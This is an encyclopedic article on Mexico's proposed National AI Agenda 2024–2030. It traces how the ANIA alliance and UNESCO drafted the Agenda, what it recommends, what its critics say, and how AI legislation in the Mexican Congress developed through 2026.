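# Mexico's Proposed National AI Agenda 2024–2030

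## How the Agenda was drafted, from the 2018 strategy to May 2024

The *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* (the Agenda) is a set of proposals for Mexican policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA, the National Artificial Intelligence Alliance) presented it in the Senate on 15 May 2024, for the federal government that would take office that October. ANIA is a group of legislators, officials, academics, companies and civil organisations. The OECD describes the Agenda in its database of AI policies as a joint effort by experts and the general public, coordinated by ANIA in collaboration with UNESCO.

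The Agenda is advisory. ANIA drew its standing from the senators who convened it, but it cannot pass laws, spend public money or instruct ministries. It can bring people together, publish their proposals and pass ideas to its members in Congress, who may file bills. The executive mostly sets federal AI policy. Each new government must issue a National Development Plan, which sets priorities for ministries, and the executive also writes a National Digital Strategy on digital government and technology. ANIA's organisers wanted both documents to cover AI.

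### The 2018 strategy and the 2020 agenda

Mexico had an AI strategy before the Agenda. In March 2018, Oxford Insights and C Minds delivered a report on AI in Mexico that the British Embassy had commissioned in cooperation with the Mexican government. Their recommendations fell into five areas, which the deputy Ignacio Loyola (2023) lists in an AI bill: government and public services, data and digital infrastructure, research and development, skills and education, and ethics and regulation.

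The government of President Enrique Peña Nieto then launched its strategy, IA-MX 2018. According to the Senate motion *Proposición con punto de acuerdo* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2023), the government planned to set up a governance framework for dialogue between sectors, map industry's uses and needs, promote Mexico's leadership abroad and open the report's recommendations to public consultation. It also planned an AI subcommittee through which experts and citizens would carry the work into the next administration. An interministerial commission approved the subcommittee on 30 April 2018. Enrique Zapata, the official who presented the strategy, said it made Mexico one of the first ten countries with clear actions on AI.

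Peña Nieto left office seven months later, and his successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, did not continue the strategy as national policy. López Obrador's own digital strategy, published in September 2021, contained nothing on AI. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), the assessment of Mexico that grew out of ANIA's work, describes it as guidelines for austerity and for using the federal administration's computer equipment. Spending on such equipment also fell, from 0.69% of the government's programmable spending in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. The simplest explanation is that nothing obliged a new government to keep the old one's plan. The 2018 strategy was executive policy, not law, and the outgoing administration had created the subcommittee that was supposed to give it continuity.

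A citizen coalition called IA2030Mx, with members from industry, academia and civil society, tried to keep the subject under discussion. In 2020 it published its own national AI agenda, with input from more than 400 people, according to UNESCO. This agenda and ANIA's are separate works by separate groups, and Buenrostro Mercado's *Propuesta para el diseño de políticas públicas para impulsar la IA* cites them as such, but writers often confuse them. In slides from 2025, SECIHTI, the federal science ministry, used the initials "ANIA" for the 2020 agenda. The mistake is easy to make because *Agenda Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* has the same initials as the alliance.

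### The alliance and the motion of May 2023

Senators became more interested in AI in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. On 15 March the Senate's science and technology committee held its first public discussion of AI. Legislators and experts talked about accountability, bias, privacy, education, work and international cooperation. They worried in particular about more convincing phishing emails, disinformation and skewed data. They concluded that Mexico needed to work out what role it wanted in AI before it could have a policy.

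ANIA followed on 20 April 2023. (UNESCO gives the date as 21 April, but Senator Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruíz, writing within six weeks of the event, gives the 20th.) Its stated purpose was to recognise and strengthen Mexico's AI "ecosystem" and to maintain an open dialogue about the technology and its effects. Lagunes Soto Ruíz, of the Green party (PVEM), was the central figure, convening its sessions and speaking for it in public. Tec de Monterrey, one of the universities, reports that it took part and that the alliance's activities included three working sessions and two national meetings, the first in October 2023.

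On 30 May Lagunes filed her motion, asking the presidency's digital strategy office and the interministerial commission on information technology to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and, if necessary, update it. Nearly three of the motion's seven pages summarise a study of how language models might affect jobs in the United States. Lagunes discusses Mexico only briefly, arguing that the country had been a pioneer but that its early work had not become a government-wide policy. Such a motion is a request, which the executive can ignore. Mexico still had no AI strategy in force when UNESCO published its assessment the following year, so the update had not happened.

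### UNESCO's method

In June 2023 ANIA asked UNESCO for technical support. The agency's member states had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and UNESCO had since developed a Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a set of questions for judging how prepared a country is to govern AI ethically. The RAM has five dimensions:

- legal and regulatory, including data protection, transparency and cybersecurity
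- sociocultural, including inclusion, public trust, health and the environment
- scientific and educational
- economic, including labour markets and investment
- technical and infrastructural, including connectivity, computing capacity and official statistics

Lagunes began the process with a Senate forum that Vocero, a news site, reported on 3 August 2023. The speakers came from several parties and included Jorge Carlos Ramírez Marín of the PRI, who chaired the science and technology committee, Miguel Ángel Mancera, who led the PRD's senators, and Javier López Casarín, who chaired the equivalent committee in the Chamber of Deputies. Gabriela Ramos spoke for UNESCO. Blanca Lilia Ibarra, president of INAI, the autonomous institute for transparency and data protection, argued that the institute should have a central role in regulating AI. She also urged the senators to fill its vacant seats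 because it lacked a quorum.

An open call then brought in participants with expertise in the RAM's subjects, who met in 18 discussion groups under six themes. In all, more than 250 people and organisations contributed to the assessment. A team from Centro-i, a Mexican organisation directed by Elena Estavillo, guided the application of the RAM and used the results to prepare a diagnosis, which combines the RAM's questions with many published indices and surveys. The recommendations came last. UNESCO credits them to the groups' conclusions, suggestions from experts and Centro-i's own views, but does not separate these sources in its list of main recommendations, so readers cannot tell which recommendations the participants asked for and which the drafting team added.

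### The Senate working tables

From September to December 2023, Lagunes and ANIA also held *mesas de trabajo*, or working tables, in the Senate on six themes.

The table on education and labour markets met in September. Senator Nadia Navarro of the PAN said that legislators should regulate the teaching of AI and give it a budget. Senator Gustavo Madero admitted that many of his colleagues did not know tools as common as ChatGPT. The academics, whom Vocero does not name, wanted AI in school curricula, training for teachers and lessons in ethical use. They saw obstacles in the gap between urban and rural schools and in Mexican pupils' weak results in mathematics and reading. They also said that AI would transform jobs and not eliminate them, but the report gives no evidence for this beyond a comparison with earlier technologies.

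In November the fourth table took up gender, inclusion and social responsibility. Lagunes called for attention to AI in election campaigns, the quality of the data government uses and data centre emissions. Madero proposed a committee to work on standards. Claudia May del Pozo, founder of the Eon Institute, asked senators for bills to bring more women into science and technology. Adriana Labardini, president of the group Conectadas, wanted Congress to revive a proposal for gender parity in the governance of business chambers. According to Vocero, she told the meeting that women hold 6% of representative posts in these chambers. That is a real problem but only loosely one of AI policy, which gives some idea of how widely the discussions ranged.

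The sixth table, on innovation and industry, drew the most varied speakers. At a session in early December, Lagunes said that the next government would have to include innovation in its National Development Plan. She thought the most urgent regulation was a constitutional reform. She added that sixteen other AI bills were under analysis, almost all dealing with crimes and the penal code. Estavillo pointed out that Mexico had no plan to retrain workers, and that only 1% of the population had reported AI skills or activities in 2022. According to Vocero, José Eduardo Mendoza, a commissioner of the competition authority COFECE, warned against writing rules in isolation from those of other countries.

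Other sessions on the same theme brought in companies. Manuel Pliego, who handled government affairs for Microsoft México, presented AI as a way to close Mexico's gap with other nations. Isaac Alcalá, head of digital markets at COFECE, suggested that government, universities and industry cooperate on training for self-regulation and ethics, with the goal of creating new research centres. Itzul Girón, who presided over a council on data and emerging technologies, said a framework was being prepared to tie the decisions of autonomous AI agents to human rights and to the professional codes of lawyers, doctors and engineers. Vocero describes the mood as favourable to regulation, on the view that it would not hold back innovation, but Madero said at another session that he leaned towards leaving these tools to private enterprise. According to Vocero, José Luis Hernández, founder of a start-up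 called White Bx Project, complained at that session that notaries, the tax authority and the economy ministry had no idea how to classify an AI company.

Lagunes later presented the conclusions of all six tables under the headings of ethics, human rights and innovation. She asked for human supervision of AI, transparency of algorithms, protection for indigenous languages and a place for AI in both the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy. Luis Ricardo Sánchez Hernández of INAI gave the conclusions on public policy and rights, evidently another of the six themes, and called for a reform of the law on personal data held by private parties. Vocero reported that José Luis Ponce López, of the national association of universities (ANUIES), wanted a robust legal framework and an education system that covered security, privacy and the environment. The two remaining themes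 were probably cybersecurity and infrastructure, because UNESCO drew on its discussion groups for its recommendations and devoted a chapter to each of these subjects.

The Senate's tables were very likely the same as UNESCO's 18 groups, though neither UNESCO nor Vocero says so. ANIA was behind both, both had six themes, and Estavillo, who led the assessment, spoke at the Senate. At least one theme had several sessions with different speakers, and three sessions on each theme would make 18. Tec de Monterrey counted three working sessions, which would also make 18 if all six groups met each time. The sources don't document this match, however, and a Senate session may not correspond exactly to one of UNESCO's groups.

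### What UNESCO found

The main finding was that Mexico had fallen behind. In an index of governments' readiness for AI, it ranked 22nd of 35 countries in 2017. By 2023 all 13 countries that ranked below it in 2017 had overtaken it, and it was 68th of 193, behind Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Argentina. In a Latin American index, Mexico scored 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68, mainly because it had no current AI strategy and no channels for public participation. UNESCO also found no budget lines for AI in federal spending and no authority clearly responsible for AI.

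In 2022, about 84% of people in Mexico's towns and cities used the internet, compared with 62% in rural areas. Only 29% of primary schools had internet access for teaching, and women made up 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages, but most have little presence online, which makes it hard to assemble training data that reflect the country.

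Mexico did much better on official statistics and transparency law, with one ranking placing it second of 138 countries for the right to information. UNESCO attributed much of this strength to INAI, which Congress later abolished. But the law on personal data held by private parties dated from 2010 and had not been significantly updated for new technology, and people harmed by misuse of their data had to prove it.

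UNESCO made 24 main recommendations and arranged them as a sequence:

1. Map the people and institutions involved in AI in Mexico, and how they affect one another.
2. Review the existing law, change it only where strictly necessary, and consider banning some high-risk systems.
3. Choose an institution to govern AI, after comparing the costs and benefits of the options.
4. Issue a national AI strategy as part of the National Development Plan, covering cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and work, and infrastructure.

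UNESCO warned that inserting the words "artificial intelligence" into existing laws does not guarantee improvement, and that uncoordinated reforms by people with different diagnoses may push in the wrong direction. That is a fair criticism of the sixteen bills Lagunes had mentioned. UNESCO left the choice of institution open, with options including a new autonomous body, an existing regulator, an interministerial commission and a coordinating office in the executive. Its claim that ethical regulation is fully consistent with innovation and growth is more debatable. Centro-i supported this claim with a cause-and-effect diagram in which good governance leads to ethical systems, more competition and more investment, but the diagram only explains how that could happen and is not evidence that it does.

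### Who did the work, and who was missing

UNESCO thanks four members of Centro-i (Estavillo, Leonardo Martínez Flores, Arzu Martínez and Brenda Ruíz), as well as Lagunes and ANIA's team. Its acknowledgements mention no donor, so they do not show who paid for the work.

The groups included legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous bodies, academics, companies, business associations and civil society organisations. Some people with a lot at stake are hard to find in the accounts of the Senate sessions. Vocero's report on the labour markets table quotes no trade unionist, and none of the speakers described above represented an indigenous organisation, although indigenous languages were among the topics. Some may have taken part as members of civil society, since the press quoted only a small fraction of the 250 or more participants.

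The near absence of the federal executive was a more serious gap. Apart from regulators, the only federal official among the speakers named in these reports was Jorge Alejandro Peralta, head of information technology at the National Lottery, who spoke in favour of science education, according to Vocero. Neither of the two bodies to which Lagunes had addressed her motion appears in the reports. UNESCO thanked the government for joining its forums in Chile and Slovenia, but named securing firm support from the federal administration as one of the main challenges ahead. The agenda thus took shape largely without the offices responsible for digital policy, even though the executive would have to carry it out.

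### The presentation of May 2024

ANIA presented the Agenda eighteen days before the general election of 2 June 2024. The timing suited a document aimed at the next government, whose National Development Plan was still unwritten. The senators who had convened the alliance were by then in the last months of their terms and would soon lose the power to file bills unless they won seats in the next Congress.

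ANIA coordinated the work on the Agenda, and INAI contributed to it. INAI's president, Ibarra, and her fellow commissioner Josefina Román Vergara took a leading part in the event, and some of the press attributed the Agenda to INAI, as in Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024). The same outlet's *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025) counts the Agenda among ANIA's achievements.

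UNESCO's assessment was released separately. According to a news release on the assessment, which Publicnow (2024) distributed in early July, the Agenda had recently been presented and the RAM had guided its construction. The two documents share a method and many contributors, but a recommendation in UNESCO's assessment is not necessarily one of ANIA's.

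## What the Agenda recommends, and what critics say is missing

The Agenda has four sets of recommendations:

- eight on public policy, with 56 actions for carrying them out
- 29 on regulation
- 14 on governance
- three on indicators for evaluation

*ANIA Mexico Use Case*, a study of the alliance that Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda (2024) wrote in partnership with Microsoft, gives the first of these counts. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, holds the study in its library. Mexico Business News reported the other counts when ANIA presented the study to senators in April 2025.

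*Mexico* (García Giorganaa, Careaga and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the country's AI law, summarizes the Agenda in detail. Careaga helped create the Agenda, according to a notice from the lawyers' own firm (Galicia Abogados, *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030*, 2024), so the summary is well informed but not independent. The lawyers also wrote, incorrectly, that Mexico had "enacted" the Agenda. A later Legal 500 guide makes clear that it was only ever a proposal. *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026), by Robles Belmont and Sued, researchers at UNAM, the national university, gives a second and more critical account.

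Neither account mentions a deadline, a sum of money or a numerical target for any recommendation. Summaries can omit such details, but lawyers would normally report a date for a new law or a major spending figure, so the Agenda probably has few of them.

ANIA adopted the OECD's definition of AI: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. This covers a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot. The 2018 strategy had defined AI as technologies that let machines do complex tasks that normally need human intelligence. It had also separated "general" AI, which could fully replicate human intellectual abilities, from "specific" AI for particular tasks. The Agenda's definition doesn't make this distinction, so a law that used it would need some further test, such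 as the level of risk, to treat the most capable general models differently from simple predictive software.

### A digital agency and stronger regulators

Nobody in the federal government was clearly in charge of AI. To address this, ANIA's main governance recommendation was to create a National Digital Agency with an AI office. According to García Giorganaa and colleagues, the office would coordinate all government agencies' work on AI and their approach to its ethics.

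Some accounts say the Agenda also recommends an ethics committee, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Por un marco regulatorio ético de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a briefing on the Mexican debate, lists a committee alongside the agency. García Giorganaa and colleagues mention only "democratic governance mechanisms" and the AI office, although one of them had worked on the Agenda. The committee may be one of the 14 governance recommendations, but not a prominent one.

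ANIA went further than UNESCO, which had left the choice of institution open. A single office can settle disagreements between ministries and give companies one place to take their questions. But the executive also buys and uses AI, so an office within it would be supervising its own colleagues. García Giorganaa and colleagues do not describe any guarantee of independence, such as fixed terms for the head of the agency.

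ANIA also recommended strengthening the authorities for data protection, consumer protection, telecommunications, competition, copyright and elections, as well as the courts, so that the new agency would not have to do everything. The lawyers explain that this would matter because checking whether an AI system meets safety standards takes specialised knowledge and resources, which existing regulators may lack. This part of the plan depended on those regulators continuing to exist, but INAI has since been abolished.

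Several later bills propose bodies like the ones ANIA wanted, and President Claudia Sheinbaum's government created a federal digital agency, the ATDT. The resemblance alone is not evidence that the Agenda led to the bills or the agency.

### Rights, regulation and neurorights

Mexico had no law specifically on AI in 2024, so courts and regulators had to apply older laws to it. García Giorganaa and colleagues give examples of where those laws fit badly. Copyright law assumes an identifiable author, who may be hard to find when a model produced the work. Someone harmed by a faulty system may not know whether to blame the developer, the company that deployed it or the user, and many developers are abroad. INAI had published non-binding recommendations on ethical AI, and the consumer protection agency PROFECO had published ethical guidelines for it.

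ANIA therefore recommended new or amended rules on:

- privacy and personal data
- copyright and other intellectual property
- neurorights
- certification of software and hardware
- cybersecurity
- data centres and cloud computing

Congress would have to pass the laws, and regulators would fill in much of the detail. ANIA wanted the rules to be introduced gradually and based on risk, so that a system that diagnoses disease, for example, would face stricter rules than one that recommends films. It was also open to self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, and to co-regulation, in which they share that work with a public authority.

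A risk-based law can ban the most dangerous uses or only require companies to document them, and the summaries do not show which ANIA had in mind. ANIA also favoured technological neutrality, the principle that rules should apply to what a product does, regardless of the technique it uses. Taken strictly, that principle counts against separate rules for AI, because a lender that discriminates does the same harm whether it uses a neural network or a spreadsheet.

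Neurorights are the most unusual item on the list. These are proposed protections for a person's brain activity and mental privacy against devices that can record or alter them. AI is relevant because software can find patterns in brain signals that a person could not read unaided. ANIA set up a technical subgroup on neurorights, and Senator Lagunes included them among the conclusions of the Senate working tables. In July 2024, two months after the Agenda's presentation, she filed a bill for a general law on neurorights and neurotechnologies, the *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024). She also led the work on the Agenda, but she may have planned the bill anyway.

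The eight policy recommendations also cover human rights, including the protection of minorities when organisations develop and use AI. At the presentation, Lagunes said that discussion of AI should be social, not purely technological or economic. Mexico Business News reported that INAI's president, Blanca Ibarra, hoped the document would make Mexico a regional benchmark. Neither statement specifies who would investigate a complaint or what remedy a person could get. The proposals for data protection law and stronger regulators matter more in practice because they would create enforceable duties.

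### Education, jobs and inclusion

Robles Belmont and Sued identify education as the Agenda's priority. ANIA wanted AI in the curriculum at every level, and continuing training for workers in digital and socio-emotional skills (presumably abilities such as communication and teamwork). García Giorganaa and colleagues describe proposals to address job displacement from automation by matching professional education and retraining to what employers need, while guaranteeing employment rights. They do not report who would pay for the retraining.

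The proposal for schools is a good example of how far ANIA's plans go from a problem towards a measurable result:

1. **Problem:** Robles Belmont and Sued find in the Agenda a concern that social inequality will follow if people lack technological education.
2. **Action:** Schools and universities would add AI to their curricula.
3. **Who would act:** The federal education ministry would have to change the national curriculum for basic education, and universities would change their own courses. Somebody would also have to train the teachers, as Lagunes had asked in the working tables' conclusions.
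4. **Indicator:** The accounts of the Agenda do not attach one to this action.

A usable indicator might be the share of schools teaching the new material, or pupils' results on a test of it, with a starting value and a date. Mexico had some of the necessary data, such as the figures on schools' internet access that UNESCO used in its assessment. Without an indicator, a government could add one page about AI to a textbook and report that it had carried out the recommendation.

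The Agenda's three recommendations on indicators may partly solve this, since each could set up a system for tracking many actions. But three indicators could not measure 56 actions individually. The OECD's database lists no evaluation of the Agenda.

More is known about what ANIA's participants wanted on gender and inclusion than about what the Agenda contains. Vocero reported that Lagunes, in the conclusions of the working tables, asked for more women to study AI and related subjects and for indigenous languages to be protected. Summaries of the Agenda confirm that it includes protection of minorities and training to reduce inequality and algorithmic bias. Training can help developers notice, for example, that a hiring system rejects women more often than men, but it would take a rule to oblige them to test for this or fix it. None of the accounts gives a target for women's participation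 or names an authority that would be responsible for it.

### Cybersecurity and regulatory sandboxes

Mexico had no general cybersecurity law when ANIA presented the Agenda. ANIA recommended one or more cybersecurity regulations, systems for managing cybersecurity risks, public awareness campaigns and principles for developing emerging technologies safely. Congress and the executive would share this work. The campaigns would be the easiest to start because they need no new law. But they mostly help people avoid fraud and do little to protect a hospital or ministry with weak systems.

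ANIA also strongly recommended regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox lets a company test a new product under supervision for a limited time, with relaxed or adapted rules. The regulator typically chooses the participants, agrees which rules to relax, limits the number of people exposed and monitors the results. It can then approve the product, refuse it or change the rules for everyone. Robles Belmont and Sued connect the sandboxes in the Agenda to innovation in cybersecurity, while García Giorganaa and colleagues list them as a general regulatory tool. ANIA set up a technical subgroup on sandboxes and, according to the OECD's database, began an analysis with the British embassy and an organisation called AMCID to promote technical exchange between Mexico and the United Kingdom.

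A sandbox is meant to let regulators learn how a technology works before they write permanent rules for it. Mexico needed this because many senators knew little about AI. But supervision takes skilled staff, and a company inside the sandbox may get an advantage over competitors outside it. People who take part in the tests need a way to claim compensation if something goes wrong. A sandbox would therefore need a legal basis and a competent regulator, so this recommendation depends on several of the others.

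### Data, infrastructure and research

ANIA's proposals for infrastructure mostly concern software and networks. Robles Belmont and Sued report that it wanted to promote open-source software and invest in telecommunications. For hardware, it preferred joint public and private funding, with the state bringing the partners together and attracting private capital. García Giorganaa and colleagues add investment in digital public infrastructure, which usually means shared systems such as digital identity and payments.

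ANIA also called for more spending on research and development in emerging technologies, AI centres of excellence and greater technological sovereignty, meaning that Mexico would depend less on foreign companies for technology it considers important. According to Robles Belmont and Sued, the economic fear behind these proposals was that Mexico would fall behind if it failed to create jobs and attract private investment.

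Finally, ANIA wanted to map the country's AI "ecosystem", and to measure and reduce the environmental effects of data centres. Mapping was also UNESCO's first step. It is a sensible place to start, but it suggests that ANIA still had incomplete information about the organisations its plan was meant to help.

### The comparison with the OECD

Robles Belmont and Sued compared the Agenda with two OECD papers, one from 2023 on how countries can build computing capacity for AI and one from 2024 on AI's future risks and benefits. (Their bibliography lists a different OECD paper for 2024, on data governance and privacy.) They compared the texts' general approach, treatment of infrastructure and investment, warnings about failures, and plans for limiting harm.

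Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a stable vision of the future that a nation or its institutions share. Robles Belmont and Sued argue that Mexico has no such vision of AI. They think "sociotechnical vanguard" fits better, a term for a fairly small group of scientists, business people, activists and officials whose vision the wider society has not yet accepted. This seems right for ANIA, which had many participants but little support from the executive branch. Members of a vanguard can disagree with each other, which may also explain why the Agenda combines technological sovereignty with a reliance on private capital.

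Their main criticism is that ANIA treated AI as a technology for Mexico to adopt, not one it could develop. The OECD papers treat large-scale computing as essential and give the state the role of investing in it, subsidising researchers' access and restricting dangerous uses. The critics argue that the Agenda does not prioritise such computing, expects the state mainly to attract investors, and substitutes awareness and media literacy for regulation. They conclude that this approach would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for Mexico to build its own scientific capacity, which they find missing from the document.

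The strongest criticism is that the Agenda says too little about computing capacity. Training and running large models takes specialised hardware, and a centre of excellence without it would have to use smaller models or rent from foreign companies. García Giorganaa and colleagues mention data centres and cloud computing only as things to regulate, and they propose nothing like a public supercomputer in their summary. Salazar (2026) noted in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* that the government's later National AI Plan gives computing more attention and includes a supercomputer called Coatlicue. Comparing ANIA with the two OECD papers on this point is somewhat unfair, because one of them is entirely about computing capacity, while ANIA also had to deal with schools, privacy and elections.

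The claim about regulation is overstated. The Agenda makes 54 recommendations, and 29 of them concern regulation, including risk-based rules, personal data and certification. Robles Belmont and Sued also credit the OECD with risk management systems, but ANIA recommended these too, for cybersecurity. It would be more defensible to say that ANIA preferred flexible regulation and left room for companies to regulate themselves, since recommendations can be numerous without being strict.

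The critics' conclusion about local capacity conflicts with their own summary, which includes research spending, centres of excellence and technological sovereignty. They could reasonably argue that these goals are empty without money or computing power, but the goals are not absent. Their environmental criticism is stronger. They note that ANIA proposed to monitor data centres but not to promote renewable energy or keep data centres out of areas where resources are scarce. ANIA also wanted some regulation of data centres, though the summaries do not show whether it would have covered water or electricity.

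Buenrostro Mercado examined the AI strategies of Germany, China, South Korea, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Japan, and recorded which elements each contained. As a second comparison, the table sets his counts beside the Agenda.

| Element | Countries with it, out of seven | What ANIA proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI | 7 | A digital agency with an AI office |
| Funding for research and innovation | 6 | More investment, with no reported amount |
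| Training for work with AI | 6 | Continuing training and retraining |
| Legal and ethical standards | 6 | 29 regulatory recommendations |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | Regulation, risk management and campaigns |
| Centres of excellence | 5 | Centres of excellence in AI |
| Infrastructure | 5 | Networks, and hardware through mixed funding |
| Public-private partnerships | 2 | The main route to hardware |

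By this measure, the Agenda covers most of what leading countries include. Its reliance on partnerships is unusual, since only two of the seven strategies include them. Robles Belmont and Sued note that the OECD also recommends partnerships, but alongside investment in nationally owned computing. The more important difference is that the seven strategies came from governments, which can fund them. ANIA had no budget, which probably made private capital more attractive.

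### A proposal centred on rights and sovereignty

In August 2024, three months after the Agenda was presented, the researcher Paola Ricaurte and colleagues proposed a different approach. They start from the position of poorer countries, which supply the AI industry with natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers but have little influence over how the world governs the technology. Ricaurte and colleagues want Mexico to design a "sovereign" AI policy through public participation and to base it on human rights, substantive equality, social justice, environmental protection and democratic values. They also want to promote a regional agenda.

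ANIA shared some of these aims, including human rights and technological sovereignty. The main difference is that ANIA largely assumed Mexico should adopt more AI and asked how to do so responsibly, whereas Ricaurte and colleagues want society to decide first what place AI should have in the country, which could include rejecting some uses. They also treat the environment as one of the policy's purposes, while ANIA's known proposals on it concern the effects of data centres.

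Ricaurte and colleagues call for action plans over the short, medium and long term, which would help with the Agenda's apparent lack of deadlines. But the wide participation they want takes time, and people who agree on social justice may still disagree about whether to accept a particular data centre. Sovereignty is also expensive if it means owning computers and training models in Mexico. ANIA avoids much of that cost by relying on private investors, but this leaves more of the decisions to them.

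## The Agenda and the AI bills in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Twenty-nine of the Agenda's recommendations concern regulation, and Congress would have to act on most of them before they became binding. Legislators have filed AI bills every year since 2023, and several resemble the Agenda, but none of the comprehensive bills had become law by late November 2026.

### How a bill becomes law

In Mexico a single deputy or senator can file a bill (*iniciativa*). The chamber sends it to one or more committees, which may rewrite it, reject it or take no action. If the committees report it, the full chamber votes, and a bill that passes goes through the same steps in the other chamber. Once both chambers pass a bill, the president can return it with objections or publish it in the official gazette, the *Diario Oficial de la Federación*.

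Amending the Constitution is harder, because it takes two thirds of the members present in each chamber and a majority of the 32 state legislatures. Some legislators want an amendment before any general AI law, because the states keep the powers that the Constitution does not give to federal authorities. Article 73 lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. AI is not among them, but commerce, telecommunications, labour and personal data held by private parties are, and these would cover much of what companies do with AI. Congress would have a weaker legal basis for telling a state police force how to use facial recognition, or a state government how to screen applicants for benefits.

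The AI bills also differ in the type of law they propose. A federal law governs matters that belong to the federal government, a general law divides duties among federal, state and municipal authorities, and a national law is a single text that authorities apply throughout the country. Legislators proposed a national law in December 2024, a federal law in April 2025 and a general law in December 2025. They evidently disagree about how much power Congress already has. In *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, Flores Alcántara (2026) favours a general law based on cooperation between levels of government, but insists on constitutional care because AI can affect fundamental rights.

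In August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of the governing party Morena in the Chamber of Deputies, filed a bill to amend Article 73 so that Congress could pass laws on "the use and implementation" of AI systems. *Proponen facultar a Congreso para legislar en materia de IA* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026) summarises her reasons. Seven states, including Jalisco and Querétaro, have legislated on AI or synthetic content since 2024, and their rules differ. Jiménez argues that Mexico is heading towards 32 parallel regimes, and that the Supreme Court noted the lack of a federal framework when it reviewed a state law. She also cites a rise in AI-related exports from 1.5% of GDP in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025. The export argument is weak because the exports seem to be largely computing equipment and electronics, while the amendment would govern how people in Mexico use AI.

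The concern about the states is better supported. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) reports that only two states define AI, although state legislators have approved 39 of the roughly 200 AI measures they have proposed. Jiménez's wording could leave the states with little role, depending on how the courts read it, whereas a Senate commission on AI has proposed an amendment that would expressly share powers with them.

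Morena could probably pass a constitutional amendment quickly if it made one a priority. The party and its allies won about two thirds of the seats in each chamber in 2024. That September, a majority of state legislatures approved its judicial reform within about a day of the Senate's vote.

### Many bills and a few narrow laws

Several of the Agenda's ideas were circulating in Congress before ANIA presented it. The deputy Ignacio Loyola filed an AI bill in 2023. In October of that year, while the Senate working tables were still meeting, another proposal called for an AI agency. That December, Lagunes counted sixteen other AI bills. By March 2024, Morena had a proposal for regulating AI. In 2021, the European Commission had also proposed sorting AI systems by risk. A later bill with an agency and risk classes could therefore have taken those ideas from many sources.

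The number of bills has kept growing since then. Jiménez's explanatory text says they have piled up since 2023 without success, which is true of the comprehensive bills, although some other reforms have passed. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) describes new federal rules on cloning performers' voices and images, and on the algorithms that digital platforms use to manage workers. These rules concern intellectual property and employment rights, which the Agenda also covers, but the overlap is not evidence that the Agenda influenced them.

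Narrow reforms are easier to pass because they affect fewer interests and usually amend a law that already has an authority to enforce it. But companies must then look for their obligations in several laws, and a harmful use of AI that none of the reforms covers may go unregulated. UNESCO had warned about this kind of uncoordinated change in its assessment of Mexico.

### ANIA's case study and the Senate commission

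The Senate elected in June 2024 created a separate commission for AI. Its chair is Rolando Zapata Bello, a former PRI governor of Yucatán, and its secretary is Juanita Guerra Mena, a senator from Lagunes's party, the PVEM. The commission is charged with analysing and evaluating how AI is developing in Mexico, and it has become the main place where senators work on a general law.

In April 2025 ANIA presented to the commission the case study that Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda had written with Microsoft. They describe ANIA as a model that other Latin American countries could copy. Besides the Agenda, they credit ANIA with documenting 14 AI projects and with AcademIA, a digital literacy programme that reached more than 3,000 people, particularly teachers, women and small businesses.

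The study also identifies three obstacles, according to Mexico Business News: low participation by the federal government, technical barriers to adopting AI, and disruption from changes of government. Its main proposal is to make ANIA a permanent advisory body, so that its work would not depend on who was in the Senate. This dependence was a practical problem because Lagunes and her colleagues had started ANIA near the end of a legislature. But a permanent body needs a legal basis and a budget, and the study's findings suggest that ANIA had little support from the federal government, which was best placed to provide them.

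Microsoft was a partner with a stake in the legislation. It sells AI products that a new law would regulate, and its head of government affairs in Mexico had spoken at the Senate working tables. The study's praise for ANIA and its call to make ANIA permanent therefore need some independent support. The finding about the federal government is more credible because it is unflattering to ANIA. It also fits the near absence of federal officials from press reports on the working tables.

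According to Mexico Business News, Senate commissions were to evaluate the study while preparing a comprehensive bill. Three months later, in July 2025, Zapata's commission published a working document for a *Ley General para Regular y Fomentar la Inteligencia Artificial en México*. El Economista sets out its sequence. Congress would first amend Article 73, to gain power over AI and divide it with the states, and Article 3, which covers education and science. It would then pass the general law and bring 17 other laws into line with it. The document has four levels of risk:

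- **Prohibited:** cognitive manipulation and social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour
- **High risk:** stronger controls
- **Limited risk:** duties of transparency
- **Minimal impact:** only the general rules that already apply to the activity

This document's four levels and two prohibited uses closely match the European Union's AI Act, which is a more likely source for them than ANIA's study. The commission had the study when it produced the document, so ANIA could have influenced it, but ANIA had recommended risk-based rules only in general terms.

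### The search for a single law

In September 2025 the two chambers began talks on a unified law. Mexico Business News' *Mexico Congress Starts Bicameral Talks on Unified AI Law* (2025) reports that the heads of their specialised committees formally exchanged proposals for principles, registries and technical standards. Eruviel Ávila of the PVEM, who chairs the deputies' science committee, wanted a "middle ground" that would not restrict developers too tightly. He also worried about employment, noting that almost a third of open IT jobs in the United States were only for AI specialists. Guerra Mena said AI was a matter of national security. Juan Antonio González of Morena asked his colleagues to merge all the existing bills into one.

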